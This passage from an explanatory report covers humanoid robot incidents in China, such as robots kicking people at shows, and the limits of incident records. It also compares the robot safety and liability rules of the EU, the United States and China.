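中国新闻周刊 reports that the shows in Xiangyang, Urumqi and Chengdu had no physical barrier. A fence placed beyond the robot's reach would probably have prevented both kicks, whoever or whatever controlled the robot. A manager at another amusement park told the magazine that his staff clear the crowd before any large movement, but that the industry has no common rules and relies on each operator to be careful.

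#### What the records leave out

In July 2026, Mint reported that humanoid makers knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. The report appeared before the Xiangyang case became widely known, and the makers did not say which injuries they would count as serious.

Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these cases, because the reports omit the number of robots in use and their hours of operation. China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and one forecast for 2026 exceeds 10 billion. Injuries could therefore increase sharply even if each hour of use became safer.

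Incident reports also depend on what gets filmed. Footage of a kick in front of a crowd spreads around the world, while a worker who jumps out of a robot's way may tell nobody. Video can also mislead. 新浪新闻's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026) reports that a widely shared clip of a Unitree robot attacking people was an Indonesian team's marketing stunt. Near misses such as the one in Project Fetch usually become public only if the organisers describe them. A useful incident record would include the control mode, the software version, the robot's speed, the distance to the person, and whether a stop worked.

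### The law

Customers and regulators can demand that a company follow standards, even though standards are not laws. In the EU, a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

#### The European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and meet safety requirements before they sell it. One requirement is to protect safety controls from tampering, including over a network. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour.

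A VLA that only picks up bearings would not need this outside assessment just because it is a learned policy. A learned detector that stops the arm when it detects a person could need it. The wording does not make clear whether the requirement covers a detector that stops changing after training.

A company that modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard and requires new protective measures. The repair firm should check whether it would take on these duties before it replaces the arm's fixed program with a VLA.

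The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and record-keeping. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The machinery rules are not delayed, so a robot sold in February 2027 must already comply with them.

The EU's new product liability rules cover injuries caused by robots that enter the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the robot was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules treat software as a product, so a faulty model update can count as a defect. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. An injured employee could claim compensation under these rules, but the repair firm could not claim for damage to a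 robot arm that it uses only for business.

#### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation and no workplace safety rule specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and state law governs most product liability claims. The country relies heavily on voluntary standards. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* describes work on adopting the new ISO 10218 as R15.06 in the United States and Z434 in Canada.

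China has gone further with standards for humanoids. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports that the country's first six national humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a recommended maximum walking speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half the pace of a stroll. Most of the other figures the newspaper gives concern performance. For example, a humanoid should update its reading of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to grasp rigid objects. One of the drafters describes such figures as a minimum. The speed limit would reduce the danger of a walking robot running into someone, but it would not have prevented the kicks in Xiangyang and Urumqi, because a robot can kick hard while barely walking.
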